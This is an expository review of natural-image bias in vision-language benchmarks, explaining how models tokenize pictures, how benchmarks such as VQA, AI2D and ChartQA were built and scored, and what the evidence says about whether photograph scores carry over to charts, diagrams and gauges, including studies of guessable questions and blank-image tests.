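# Natural-Image Bias in Multimodal Benchmarks: Do Scores on Photographs Carry Over to Charts and Diagrams?

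## What picture-question tests measure and which pictures they use

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test these models mostly by visual question answering (VQA), which means asking them written questions about pictures. They run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of pictures, questions and agreed answers, and report the share it answers correctly. In many of the best-known benchmarks, the pictures are photographs of everyday life, but users often give the models sales charts, flowcharts or wiring diagrams. Natural-image bias is this overrepresentation of photographs in the tests. The concern is that a model's score on photographs may not reliably predict how well it handles other kinds of pictures.

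### From picture to score

A typical test item in *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) consists of a line chart of opinions about Brazil's economy, the question "What is the peak value of the orange line?" and the right answer, 87.

A model starts by cutting the chart into small squares, or patches. This method goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, classifies pictures very well when it receives them as a sequence of patches, like the words in a sentence. Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a current model that runs on a home computer. Its patches measure 14 pixels on a side, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them. The vision encoder, a network of about 1.8 billion parameters, turns each patch into a vector, a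 list of numbers describing its contents. The model then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, leaving 16 × 16 = 256 "visual tokens", and a small adapter converts these into the format that the language part uses for words. The language part, with some 25 billion parameters, reads the tokens together with the question and writes an answer.

Most current models follow this plan with different numbers. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts: an encoder, a merger that also combines each two-by-two block of vectors into one, and a language model. According to *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL uses H × W / (16 × 16 × 4) tokens for a picture of height H and width W, or 784 for a picture of 896 by 896 pixels. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a maximum of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per picture, while Muse Glimmer uses up to 4,096. Some models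 have no vision encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes an encoder-free design in which a single linear projection feeds the raw pixels of each patch into the language model. A separate encoder is still the "dominant paradigm", according to the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026).

These numbers matter more for a chart than for a photograph. In Muse Glimmer, one token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. A slice of pizza in a photograph covers dozens of these squares. If the vertical axis of the Brazil chart runs from 0 to 100 over 350 pixels, one square spans 8 points, so peaks of 84 and 91 can fall within the same token. The token's vector may still record where the line runs within the square, so the grid doesn't set a hard limit on precision. But the detail that decides the answer is a much smaller part of the model's input than in the photograph.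 Doubling the chart's size helps because each square then spans 4 points.

Under the ChartQA rule, a numeric answer is correct if it is within 5% of the true value, and any other answer must match exactly. If the true value is 87, answers from 82.65 to 91.35 are accepted, so 85 passes and 92 fails. Masry and colleagues took the rule from *PlotQA* by Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), who considered an exact match too strict for values read off an axis. This view has some support, since even with the 5% allowance their own annotators scored only 80.47% on 5,860 questions about 160 plots, and most of the errors came from numerical precision.

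A relative tolerance can be too strict or too loose. For a bar of height 2, it allows an error of only 0.1, even on an axis that runs to 1,000, where nobody could see such a difference. Another question about the Brazil chart has the answer 2015, and the rule, taken literally, would accept any year from 1915 to 2115.

Photograph tests need a different rule, because people describe the same thing in different words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected ten human answers to every question and gave a model's answer the score

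min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

An answer that three people gave earns full marks, and one that two people gave earns two thirds. (In practice they averaged over all groups of nine out of the ten people, which brings the two values down to 0.9 and 0.6.)

Multiple choice makes marking trivial and brings in luck. The score that blind guessing earns on average is the chance level: 50% for yes-or-no questions, 25% for four options, close to zero for free answers. Consider a model that reads half of the pictures correctly and guesses on the rest. It will score 75% on a yes-or-no test, 62.5% on a four-option test and about 50% on a test with free answers, though its ability is the same throughout. If s is the score and c the chance level, the share of questions that the model really answered is

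k = (s − c) / (1 − c).

The formula assumes that wrong guesses fall evenly over the options, which understates how much guessing can raise a score. Agrawal and colleagues also offered their questions with 18 options each. Random guessing would score 5.6% on that version, but a program that always answered "yes" scored 29.66%.

### Resemblance and convention

A natural image is a photograph of real objects or scenes, or a picture made to look like one. Part of the image represents a pizza, for example, because it looks like a pizza. An abstract image consists of lines, shapes, symbols and text whose meaning depends on convention. In a chart of opinions on the Brazilian economy, an orange line represents a group of answers because the legend assigns that colour to the group, and the axes give the year and percentage for each point.

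In flowcharts and circuit diagrams, much of the meaning lies in how the elements are connected, so a reader can recognise every element and still miss most of the content. Kembhavi, Salvato and colleagues (2016), in *A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images*, describe a diagram as a space, a set of elements placed in it and a set of relations among the elements. They use the arrow to show that the same mark can mean different things in different diagrams. In a food web it usually means that one animal eats another, in a water cycle it means a change such as evaporation, and in a drawing of the planets it often means rotation.

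*DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) points out that a small change can affect far more of a chart than of a photograph. Shuffling the colours in a bar chart's legend changes what every value in the chart belongs to, whereas repainting the fire hydrant in a street photograph changes only the answers to questions about the hydrant. The meaning of a word can also depend on the chart. "Red" means the same thing in every photograph, but the red bars in a chart may be last year's sales or the votes for a party, and the model has to work out which from that chart alone.

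None of this shows which kind of picture is harder. Kembhavi and colleagues also point out that people who draw diagrams leave out much of what makes photographs difficult, including clutter, texture and shading. A chart has no bad lighting, and its parts usually don't cover one another.

Some pictures fall between the two kinds. A photograph of a wall clock is a natural image, and a model can recognize the clock by resemblance, but to tell the time it must know what the two hands mean, as it would with a drawn dial. The question can therefore matter as much as the picture. Infographics often mix drawings of people or buildings with bars and percentages. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a later chart benchmark, counts infographics and dashboards as charts, which is reasonable where the questions are about the data. A screenshot may contain a photograph, but it is mostly text, buttons and icons, so it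 belongs with the abstract images.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. The clip-art scenes in the VQA dataset are called "abstract scenes", though they show children in a park or a man at a table. Kembhavi and colleagues kept them apart from diagrams because they "still depict real world scenes". *IconQA* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) groups the same scenes with diagrams, and in a table of datasets it labels CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered cubes, balls and cylinders, as "natural". By the definitions used here, the CLEVR pictures are natural images because they imitate photographs of solid objects. The clip-art is a borderline case, closer to photographs than to charts.

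### How the test sets came apart

The first large benchmark already included both photographs and clip art. Agrawal and colleagues took 204,721 photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection, whose makers had looked for scenes with several objects in a rich context. They paid crowd workers to write three questions for each photograph and told them to stump a "smart robot" by asking something that any person could answer from the picture. They also added 50,000 clip-art scenes, which people assembled on screen from 20 adjustable paper-doll figures, 31 animals and more than 100 objects. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) calls the two parts VQA-real and VQA-abstract.

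Researchers used clip-art because object recognition was weak at the time. In *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*, Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) explained that a program cannot count the cellphones in a photograph if it cannot detect cellphones. In a clip-art scene, the software already has data on every object and its properties, so researchers could work on understanding and answering the questions. They hoped that once recognition improved, some of the methods would carry over from these drawings to photographs, which were then the harder case.

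A year later, Kembhavi and colleagues built AI2D, a benchmark for diagrams. They searched Google Images with chapter titles from science textbooks for the first six school grades and collected more than 15,000 four-option questions about the results. *AI2D-RST* (2019), which adds annotation to part of the collection, puts the full collection at 4,903 diagrams. *Introducing the diagrammatic semiotic mode* (2020) notes that the search returned work by students and teachers as well as professional designers, so the drawings vary a good deal in quality.

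The first large chart benchmarks used synthetic charts, although FigureSeer, a smaller collection from 2016, had already taken its figures from research papers. In *FigureQA*, Kahou, Michalski and colleagues (2017) plotted invented data with software and asked only yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer. For DVQA, Kafle and colleagues generated synthetic bar charts, labelled them with common nouns and allowed answers other than yes and no. The builder of a synthetic chart knows every value exactly and can make millions of questions at almost no cost, but synthetic charts lack the variety of real ones. Methani and colleagues came closer to real charts with PlotQA by plotting real statistics from the World Bank and similar sources, and they based their question templates on 7,000 questions from crowd workers. For ChartQA, Masry and colleagues collected published charts, with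 9,608 questions written by people and 23,111 that a language model generated from written chart summaries.

The AI2D, DVQA and PlotQA papers reported that methods for photographs did badly on diagrams and charts, but these results are easy to overinterpret. Programs of the period usually picked an answer from a fixed list; Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers. Such a list doesn't include a chart label such as "Jan-Apr" or a value such as 0.43. Methani and colleagues tested two existing systems on PlotQA, BAN and LoRRA, which scored 0.01% and 0.02%. They acknowledged that the comparison might seem unfair, since neither system could produce most of the answers. These near-zero scores came largely from the answer list, so they have little bearing on whether current models, which write free text, can read a chart.

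Lu and colleagues criticised questions about diagrams from school subjects because the scores do not show why a model failed. A model that gets a geometry or biology question wrong may have misread the drawing or may not know the subject. They therefore built IconQA from maths exercises for children up to third grade, with coloured icons as pictures and tasks such as counting, comparing and telling the time.

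| Benchmark | Pictures | Questions | Where the pictures came from | Form of answer | Built by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, photographs (2015) | 204,721 | 614,163 | COCO photographs | free, or 18 options | Agrawal and colleagues |
| VQA, clip-art (2015) | 50,000 | 150,000 | scenes people composed on screen | free, or 18 options | Agrawal and colleagues |
| AI2D (2016) | 4,903 | over 15,000 | Google Images | four options | Kembhavi and colleagues |
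| FigureQA (2017), all parts | 180,000 | 2,388,698 | software plots of invented data | yes or no | Kahou and colleagues |
| DVQA (2018) | 300,000 | 3,487,194 | software bar charts of invented data | free | Kafle and colleagues |
| PlotQA (2019) | 224,377 | 28,952,641 | software plots of real statistics | free, 5% tolerance | Methani and colleagues |
| IconQA (2021) | 96,817 | 107,439 | children's maths exercises | choice of pictures or texts, or fill in the blank | Lu and colleagues |
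| ChartQA (2022) | 20,882 | 32,719 | Statista, Pew, Our World in Data, OECD | free, 5% tolerance | Masry and colleagues |

### What a score on one kind of picture permits

Each kind of picture has its own benchmark, so a model gets a separate score for each, and often has scores for only some of them. Someone with a score on one kind of picture might want to infer at least two things about another. The first is the level of the score. If a model gets 80% on photographs, they might expect it to get roughly 80% on comparable questions about charts. The second is the ranking of models. If model A beats model B on photographs, they might expect A to beat B on charts too. The ranking can carry over even when the level does not. If every model scored 20 points lower on charts than on photographs, the photograph scores would be useless for deciding whether to trust a model with a chart, but they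 would still show which model to pick.

Kembhavi and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of transfer by training a network design from the VQA project on the VQA dataset, then testing it on the diagram questions of AI2D. It scored 29.06%, where chance is 25%. Corrected for guessing, that is equivalent to answering about 5% of the questions. The same design had answered more than half of the open questions about photographs, so its photograph score did not predict its level on diagrams. Training on the wrong pictures can explain only a small part of the failure, because the network still reached only 32.90% after training on AI2D itself, and a system that Kembhavi and colleagues designed for diagrams reached only 38.47%. The network may have been too weak for diagrams, or it may have lacked the necessary science knowledge.

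The same difficulty affects comparisons between recent scores. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports 78.8 on CharXiv Reasoning, a test on charts from scientific papers, and 75.4 on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots. The two tests differ in task, marking and item difficulty as well as in the kind of picture, and any of these differences could produce or hide a gap of several points, so the scores don't show whether the model reads charts better than screenshots. Isolating the effect of the picture requires a matched comparison, which keeps the kind of task the same and changes the kind of picture.

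Researchers and users of these models hold three views on whether scores on photographs carry over to charts and diagrams. The first is that photographs are easier for models, so a photograph score overstates how well a model reads charts, flowcharts and schematic diagrams. The second is that many questions can be guessed without looking properly at the picture, which inflates scores on photographs and diagrams alike. The third is that the gap was real but training has since largely closed it, because developers now train their models on millions of charts, screenshots and document pages.

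## The view that photograph-based scores overstate competence

Many of the researchers who build benchmarks for charts and diagrams think that photograph scores make models look better than they are. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models learned to see mostly from photographs and the captions that came with them.
2. The popular tests used the same kind of picture.
3. Skill with photographs carries over poorly to charts, flowcharts and schematic diagrams.
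4. So a high score on a popular test is evidence of skill with photographs, and anyone who reads it as a measure of visual understanding in general will expect too much of the model.

This view depends mostly on the claim that skill with photographs carries over poorly to charts and diagrams. If a model could apply what it learned from photographs to a wiring diagram, it wouldn't matter which pictures its developers and testers had used.

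The claim about training data is easier to check. *Structure-aware Contrastive Learning for Diagram Understanding of Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the focus on general visual content as a main bottleneck in training but does not quantify it. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an existing model to sort two billion pictures from the web. Only 1.3% showed charts, tables or documents, though that is still about 26 million pictures. A looser filter, which accepted any picture with text in it, such as a street sign or a label, kept 50.3%.

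### Why a model raised on photographs might misread a chart

Lu and colleagues made an early version of the argument when they introduced IconQA, writing that vision networks trained on photographs were likely to miss what mattered in a diagram. They therefore collected 645,687 icons in 377 classes, trained a network to name them, and used that network in their own model. The benefit was small. Replacing it with a network trained on photographs lowered the model's scores, which were between 75% and 83%, by 0.95 points on questions with pictures as options, 1.43 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 2.49 on questions with text options. In both versions the rest of the model trained on IconQA questions, which may have made up for most of what the photograph features lacked. Icons are also an easy case because they look like the things they depict, such as a giraffe.

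Later versions of the argument blame the way vision encoders learn. Many models took their encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns each picture in a batch into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. For picture i, training lowers the loss

−log( exp(s(i,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)) ),

where s(i,j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j. The loss is close to zero as soon as the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. Suppose the chart about Brazil's economy has the caption "Brazilians' views of the economy", and the other captions in the batch are about dogs, kitchens and football. An encoder that registers a line chart and the word "Brazil" already makes the match. Nothing in the loss rewards it for recording whether the orange line peaks at 87 or at 57.

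*Position* (2025), a paper on how models combine seeing and reasoning, generalizes this into the hypothesis that the encoder keeps what is easy to describe in words and drops the rest. A model with such an encoder can identify a cat on a table but struggles to tell whether two line segments cross. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey, calls the same weakness "geometric blindness" and gives stroke width and colour gradients as examples of what encoders miss.

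Resolution is the other possible cause. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Multimodal Self-Instruct* that most models at the time shrank every picture to 336 by 336 pixels. This shrinks a chart 1,344 pixels wide by a factor of four. A line 2 pixels thick becomes half a pixel thick and fades into the background, and digits 16 pixels high shrink to 4 pixels, which is too small to read. But a vertical axis of 900 pixels keeps 225, so on a scale from 0 to 100 each pixel still covers less than half a point. Shrinking should therefore do more harm to thin lines and small labels than to the heights of bars.

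### Eight kinds of abstract image

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the encoder and the resolution explained why models had done so badly on their benchmark. They built the benchmark mostly with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. It generated an idea for a picture, such as a flowchart for attending a conference, then made up the data and wrote code to draw it. It then wrote questions and answers from the code, which fixes every value in the picture. Zhang and colleagues dropped ideas whose code still failed after three retries, used the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 to screen out cluttered or illegible pictures, and chose each answer by a vote among several generated ones. This left 3,658 pictures and 11,193 questions.

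| Kind of picture | Questions | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 3,018 | 93.5 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 10.5 | 30.3 |
| Tables | 1,108 | 95.1 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 15.8 | 51.8 |
| Road maps | 3,000 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 37.8 | 0.3 | 67.7 |
| Dashboards | 1,013 | 85.3 | 54.0 | 54.8 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Relation graphs | 822 | 82.5 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 29.6 | 30.1 |
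| Flowcharts | 1,451 | 65.5 | 49.2 | 54.3 | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| Visual puzzles | 529 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Floor plans and other layouts | 252 | 97.6 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Average of the eight | 11,193 | 82.1 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 15.4 | 32.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 64.7%, GPT-4o 60.0% and two undergraduates 82.1%. (The paper's main text swaps the two models' averages, but the scores for the eight kinds of picture produce the order given here.) The gap between models and people was widest on dashboards, such as clocks, speedometers and thermometers, where the best model scored 54.8% and people 85.3%. Shown a clock reading 8:10, GPT-4V answered 10:10 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 2:42. These models are old, and their scores are now of historical interest.

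Zhang and colleagues also thought that photograph scores hid differences between models. They wrote that open models fell far behind closed ones on abstract images, although the two groups did about equally well on tests of what a picture contains. In that case, neither the level of scores nor the ranking of models would carry over. However, they give no photograph scores to support this, and their own results are more mixed than the claim suggests. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, averaged 48.1%, just behind GPT-4V at 49.5%, and another small open model, InternVL2-8B, had the best score on relation graphs, 61.3%.

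### What extra training did and didn't fix

The more informative half of the study is a training experiment. Zhang and colleagues generated another 62,476 items in the same way (34,590 about charts, 10,886 about tables and 17,000 about road maps) and tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on them for four hours. Its score on road maps rose from 0.3% to 67.7%, higher than that of any of the commercial models. Its scores also rose from 10.5% to 30.3% on charts and from 15.8% to 51.8% on tables.

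The model kept the same design and input resolution throughout, so downscaled images can't explain its original score of 0.3% on maps. Part of what it learned was probably how to answer, because map answers are scored by the share of landmarks named in the right order, and a route described without landmarks earns nothing. The training maps also came from the same generator as the test maps. Even so, a lack of suitable training data explains a large part of the original failure.

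The same experiment counts against the view that reading abstract images is a single skill that models lack. The tuned model improved little on the five kinds of picture missing from the training data, gaining 6.4 points on layouts, 2.7 on flowcharts, 0.5 on relation graphs, 0.2 on puzzles and nothing on dashboards. It gained only 4 points on ChartQA, whose charts come from real publications, against almost 20 on the generated charts. Training on charts alone raised the score on tables from 15.8% to 26.7%, but training on road maps alone lowered it to 10.3% and slightly lowered the score on charts, to 9.8%. If this is typical, photograph scores and chart scores both overstate how well a model reads dashboards.

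### Weaknesses of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 54.8% on drawn clocks and gauges, but they tested no photographs. Their results can't establish that abstract images are harder for models, because the same models might have done no better on photographed clocks and gauges. A later benchmark, VRIQ, includes a photograph condition.

The questions and answers are also machine-generated. Four graduate students checked a tenth of them and rated the accuracy of the answers 4.3 out of 5, up from 3.5 before filtering, so some of the official answers are probably wrong. Those errors would lower the scores of both models and people. The two undergraduates got only 65.5% on flowcharts and 62.5% on puzzles. Their scores might reflect wrong answers in the key, strict marking or hard questions, but two people are too few to tell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them almost exactly on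 puzzles, but this doesn't show that it solved puzzles as well as people do.

A model's score can depend heavily on who writes the questions. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, found that PaliGemma, a small model from Google, scored 88.5% on ChartQA's machine-written questions and 54.2% on its human-written ones. They attribute the gap to the model's training, since almost three quarters of ChartQA's training questions are machine-written. A model that has never trained on such questions wouldn't get the same advantage, but the 34-point gap is a reason for caution about any benchmark without human-written questions.

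### Newer encoders, larger pictures, different data

Developers have largely removed the 336-pixel limit. The 2025 survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* describes two common methods. One stretches the encoder's position codes so it accepts larger pictures. The other cuts the picture into pieces of the size the encoder expects and processes them alongside a shrunken copy of the whole. Muse Glimmer's maximum of 4,096 tokens corresponds to a square picture of about 1,792 pixels a side.

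The resolution limit did matter while it lasted. Fan and colleagues compared two versions of SigLIP 2, a more recent caption-trained encoder, in otherwise identical models. Going from 224 to 384 pixels raised the average on tests of text and charts from 42.1% to 58.4%, but raised the average on general questions, most of them about photographs, only from 74.4% to 76.6%. This is good evidence for the overstatement view, because someone who compared the two versions on photographs would have thought them nearly equal. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) also reports a notable drop on tasks that depend on resolution when the input is capped at about 378 by 378 pixels.

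Increasing image resolution stops helping beyond some point. In *Simple o3* (2025), the model scored 1.7% higher on CharXiv's scientific charts at medium resolution than at high resolution. The paper suggests that the extra tokens make it harder for the model to attend to the right region.

The case against caption-trained encoders has held up less well. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP a chart with one true caption and several false ones that differed in a detail, such as 40.6% instead of 76.3%. CLIP chose correctly 25.5% of the time, where chance was 21.3%. They then built a vision-language model on CLIP, kept the encoder frozen, and trained the rest on 250,000 chart samples. The average over ten scores, nearly all on charts, rose from 25.9% to 53.2%, and ChartQA rose from 18.3% to 53.0%. Much of the detail must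 already have been in CLIP's vectors, in a form that simple matching could not pick up, so the near-chance result does not establish geometric blindness.

Liu and colleagues also retrained CLIP on charts, mixing in false captions of this sort so that the exact number affected the loss. Its matching score doubled to 51.4%. But in the full models, the retrained encoder added only 2.6 points with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 5.0 points with a 3.8-billion-parameter one. The encoder therefore limited performance, but less than the lack of chart training did. On PlotQA, where many answers are values read off an axis, the larger model still reached only 45.1%. This may be partly because both encoders worked at 336 pixels.

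Other results support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues reached 86.3% on ChartQA with the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5, which scored 17.8%. They had language models write code and questions for 400,000 pictures in nine categories, including charts, diagrams and electrical circuits, and added existing datasets. They also changed the language component and the image preprocessing, so the training data isn't the only difference between the two models, but the result shows that a model with a CLIP encoder can score highly on charts. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL's newer encoder strongly retains the slant of textured surfaces, though this isn't the kind of geometry needed to read a flowchart.

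The choice of training pictures mattered more for reading charts than captions did in experiments by Fan and colleagues. They trained encoders with and without captions on the same two billion web pictures. If captions made encoders discard geometry, the caption-free encoder should have read charts better, but it scored 23.3% on ChartQA against 32.8% for the caption-trained one. (Larger encoders and more training closed most of the gap.) They then retrained the caption-free encoder on only the 1.3% of pictures with charts, tables or documents, repeating them until it had seen as many examples as before. Its ChartQA score rose to 47.5%, well above the caption-trained encoder's. Its score on general questions fell only from 72.8% to 70.7%, presumably in part because all the models' later training included photographs. An encoder trained on charts and documents seems to handle photographs better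 than one trained on photographs handles charts.

### Carry-over to untrained pictures

More training data helps models with the kinds of images it contains, but newer work agrees with Zhang and colleagues that it often helps little with other kinds. According to *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding*, encoders trained on bar and line charts frequently fail on radar plots and tree diagrams. The same problem occurs with photographs. When Yang and colleagues wrote 100 questions about photographs of nutrition labels, open models trained on millions of images did poorly compared with GPT-4V. Their own model overtook most of these open models after they tuned it on 7,000 synthetic labels.

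For dashboards, *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,272 photographs of measuring instruments and 1,170 synthetic pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 18 models, read 30.2% of the photographs and 26.3% of the synthetic pictures correctly. The comparison is only rough because the two sets contain different instruments and some of the synthetic pictures are photorealistic, so they count as natural images too. The gaps were also larger, and in opposite directions, for different types of instrument. Gemini did better on photographed dials than on synthetic ones (31.5% against 18.3%) but worse on photographed rulers and other straight scales (21.9% against 40.0%).

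Still, 30.2% is a very low score for photographs. Gemini got the unit right on 96.2% of them, so it usually recognized what it was looking at but often misread the value. A benchmark of photographs can therefore be hard for models if the questions require reading values instead of recognizing objects. Photograph scores may have been high partly because most questions about photographs test recognition. Models also default to familiar answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for 73% of the photographed clocks, the time advertisers usually set clocks to.

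Lin and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness by training on 3,900 synthetic pictures. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B for each correct reading, raised its score on synthetic pictures from 10.9% to 35.2%, but on photographs only from 14.6% to 19.7%. Training it directly on the correct answers raised the synthetic score to 29.7% and lowered the photograph score to 12.5%. Most of the gain on synthetic pictures did not carry over to photographs, even though the task was the same and the instruments were of familiar types.

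## The view that guessable questions, not picture type, inflate scores

The second view is that scores are inflated by questions a model can answer from the wording, the options or general knowledge. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the right answer without reading the picture as intended. On this view, replacing photographs with diagrams doesn't make scores more trustworthy unless someone also checks that the questions can't be guessed. A gap between photograph and diagram scores may only mean that one set of questions was easier to guess.

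### Language priors and the repair in VQA v2

The first VQA dataset already had this problem. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of its questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions starting with "Do you see a" would score 87%. These regularities, called language priors, arose partly because the workers hired by Agrawal and colleagues saw each photograph as they wrote questions about it, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one. The answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time.

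The dataset needs to balance P(A | Q), the distribution of answers A to a given question Q. Balancing answers only across the whole dataset wouldn't help, because questions about clocks could stay at 98% "yes" as long as other questions leaned towards "no", as those starting with "Is the man standing" did (69% "no").

Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second picture for every question. A worker saw the 24 photographs that a vision network rated most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new picture.

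Suppose the question is "Is the man standing?" and the original photograph shows a man sitting on a bench. The worker picks a similar photograph of a man standing next to a bench, so the two answers are "no" and "yes". A program that receives only the text gives the same answer both times, so it is right once and scores 50% on the pair. On the original questions of this type, always answering "no" would have scored 69%.

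The repair, known as VQA v2, was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 (a banana that isn't yellow is hard to find, for example). In about 9% of the pairs, the new picture had the same majority answer as the old one. Of 100 original questions, 22 keep a single picture and 78 get a second, which makes 178 items. If 7 of the 78 pairs share an answer, a text-only program that knew one right answer to every question could get 22 + 71 + 14 = 107 items right, or 60%.

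Still, balancing the dataset removed a good deal of guessing. A text-only program trained on the old dataset scored 48.2% on the old test pictures and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The original VQA model, which has a similar design but also sees the picture, fell from 54.4% to 47.6%. Goyal and colleagues concluded that existing models had learned to exploit language priors, and the two drops support this. Both programs lost 6.8 points, so balancing lowered the score from guessing but did not change the small gain from seeing the picture, which stayed at 6.2 points.

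Questions about the clip-art scenes also had to be balanced. A team that included Goyal had already done this for yes-or-no questions by asking people to edit each scene until the answer changed.

### The blank-image test

The blank-image test measures guessing more directly. Researchers ask the same questions but remove the picture or replace it with a uniform grey one. Models still do well on it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the pictures and 54.3% without them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks, three of them medical and two made of videos. Without any pictures, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

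The share of accuracy a model keeps without the pictures exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 40% on a four-option test with the pictures and 28% without them keeps 70% of its accuracy. After correction for chance, the scores fall to 20% and 4%, so it keeps only a fifth.

Luck can't explain another result from the same study. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, without the images. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the model could learn patterns in how they were written.

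According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), models guess so readily because a model that ignores the picture does almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses it, and because the training data contain no examples with a missing picture. The paper also reports that, for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the picture. This figure is hard to interpret, because on four-option questions at least one of five independent guessers would be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). A more useful result is that the picture added between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on which of the ten domains was tested. Benchmark scores that include such different amounts of guessing can't be compared at face value.

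Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when they told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the picture were there. A test that announces the blank can therefore understate how well a model normally scores without the picture. Repeating the questions helps to separate luck from real shortcuts. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without pictures tried 522 tasks three times each. It passed 67 of them at least once but only 4 every time, so nearly all its successes were luck. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds two further conditions, one that removes only the question and one that leaves only the options, where a high score means that the model is exploiting a flaw in the wrong answers.

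### Photographs built to resist guessing

*NaturalBench* (2024) shows how low scores on photographs can be when guessing doesn't help. Its builders started with captioned photographs and searched for similar pairs in which CLIP and another matching model, BLIP-2, had matched a picture with the other picture's caption. ChatGPT used the two captions to write questions that should have different answers for the two pictures. Two people then checked each item. The benchmark has 10,000 items, 7,600 in English and the rest in Chinese or Hindi.

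Each group has two photographs and two questions. Suppose one photograph shows a dog on a sofa and the other a dog under a table. The answer to "Is the dog on the sofa?" is yes for the first photograph and no for the second, and the answers to "Is the dog under the table?" are the reverse. A program that can't see the photographs and doesn't guess at random gives the same answer to a question both times, so it gets exactly two of the four right, regardless of any prior knowledge about dogs. The main score gives a point only when all four answers are right, so this program scores zero, while tossing a coin for each answer scores (1/2)⁴ = 6.3% on average.

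People scored 92.1% on this measure, OpenAI's o3 55.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.3% and GPT-4o 39.6%. The strict scoring makes the gap look wider than it is. On single answers, o3 was right 86.1% of the time and people 97.5%. If o3's errors were scattered at random, it would get all four answers right in 0.861⁴ = 55% of the groups, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation for LLaVA-1.5-13B gives 23%, but it scored only 14.8%. It often gave the same answer to a question for both pictures, which guarantees that one of the two is wrong.

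The builders also adjusted each model's decision threshold so that it had to give each of the two answers twice within a group. GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment makes guessing easier, raising the chance score to 17%, because there are only six ways to place two answers of each kind. Even so, the result suggests that GPT-4o had detected much of the difference between the pictures but was biased towards one answer.

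The benchmark uses pictures selected because CLIP confuses them, and many of the tested models use CLIP as their encoder, so these results don't measure how models do on ordinary photographs.

The best evidence for this view comes from a side experiment in *NaturalBench*, which trained GPT-3.5, without pictures, on half of the questions and answers in each of six older benchmarks and tested it on the other half. GPT-3.5 did far better than chance, and on some benchmarks it matched LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had trained with the pictures. One of the six was AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams. Trained and tested the same way on NaturalBench's own questions, which are about photographs, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. The difference came from how people had constructed the questions.

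### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

The blank-image test misses some shortcuts because the model needs the picture to use them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed models a puma with five legs and asked how many legs it had. The models answered four, presumably because they recognised the animal and recalled the usual number instead of counting.

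The team made 1,392 altered pictures of this sort, using image generators for the animals and logos and drawing the rest with software. Five models from early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones.

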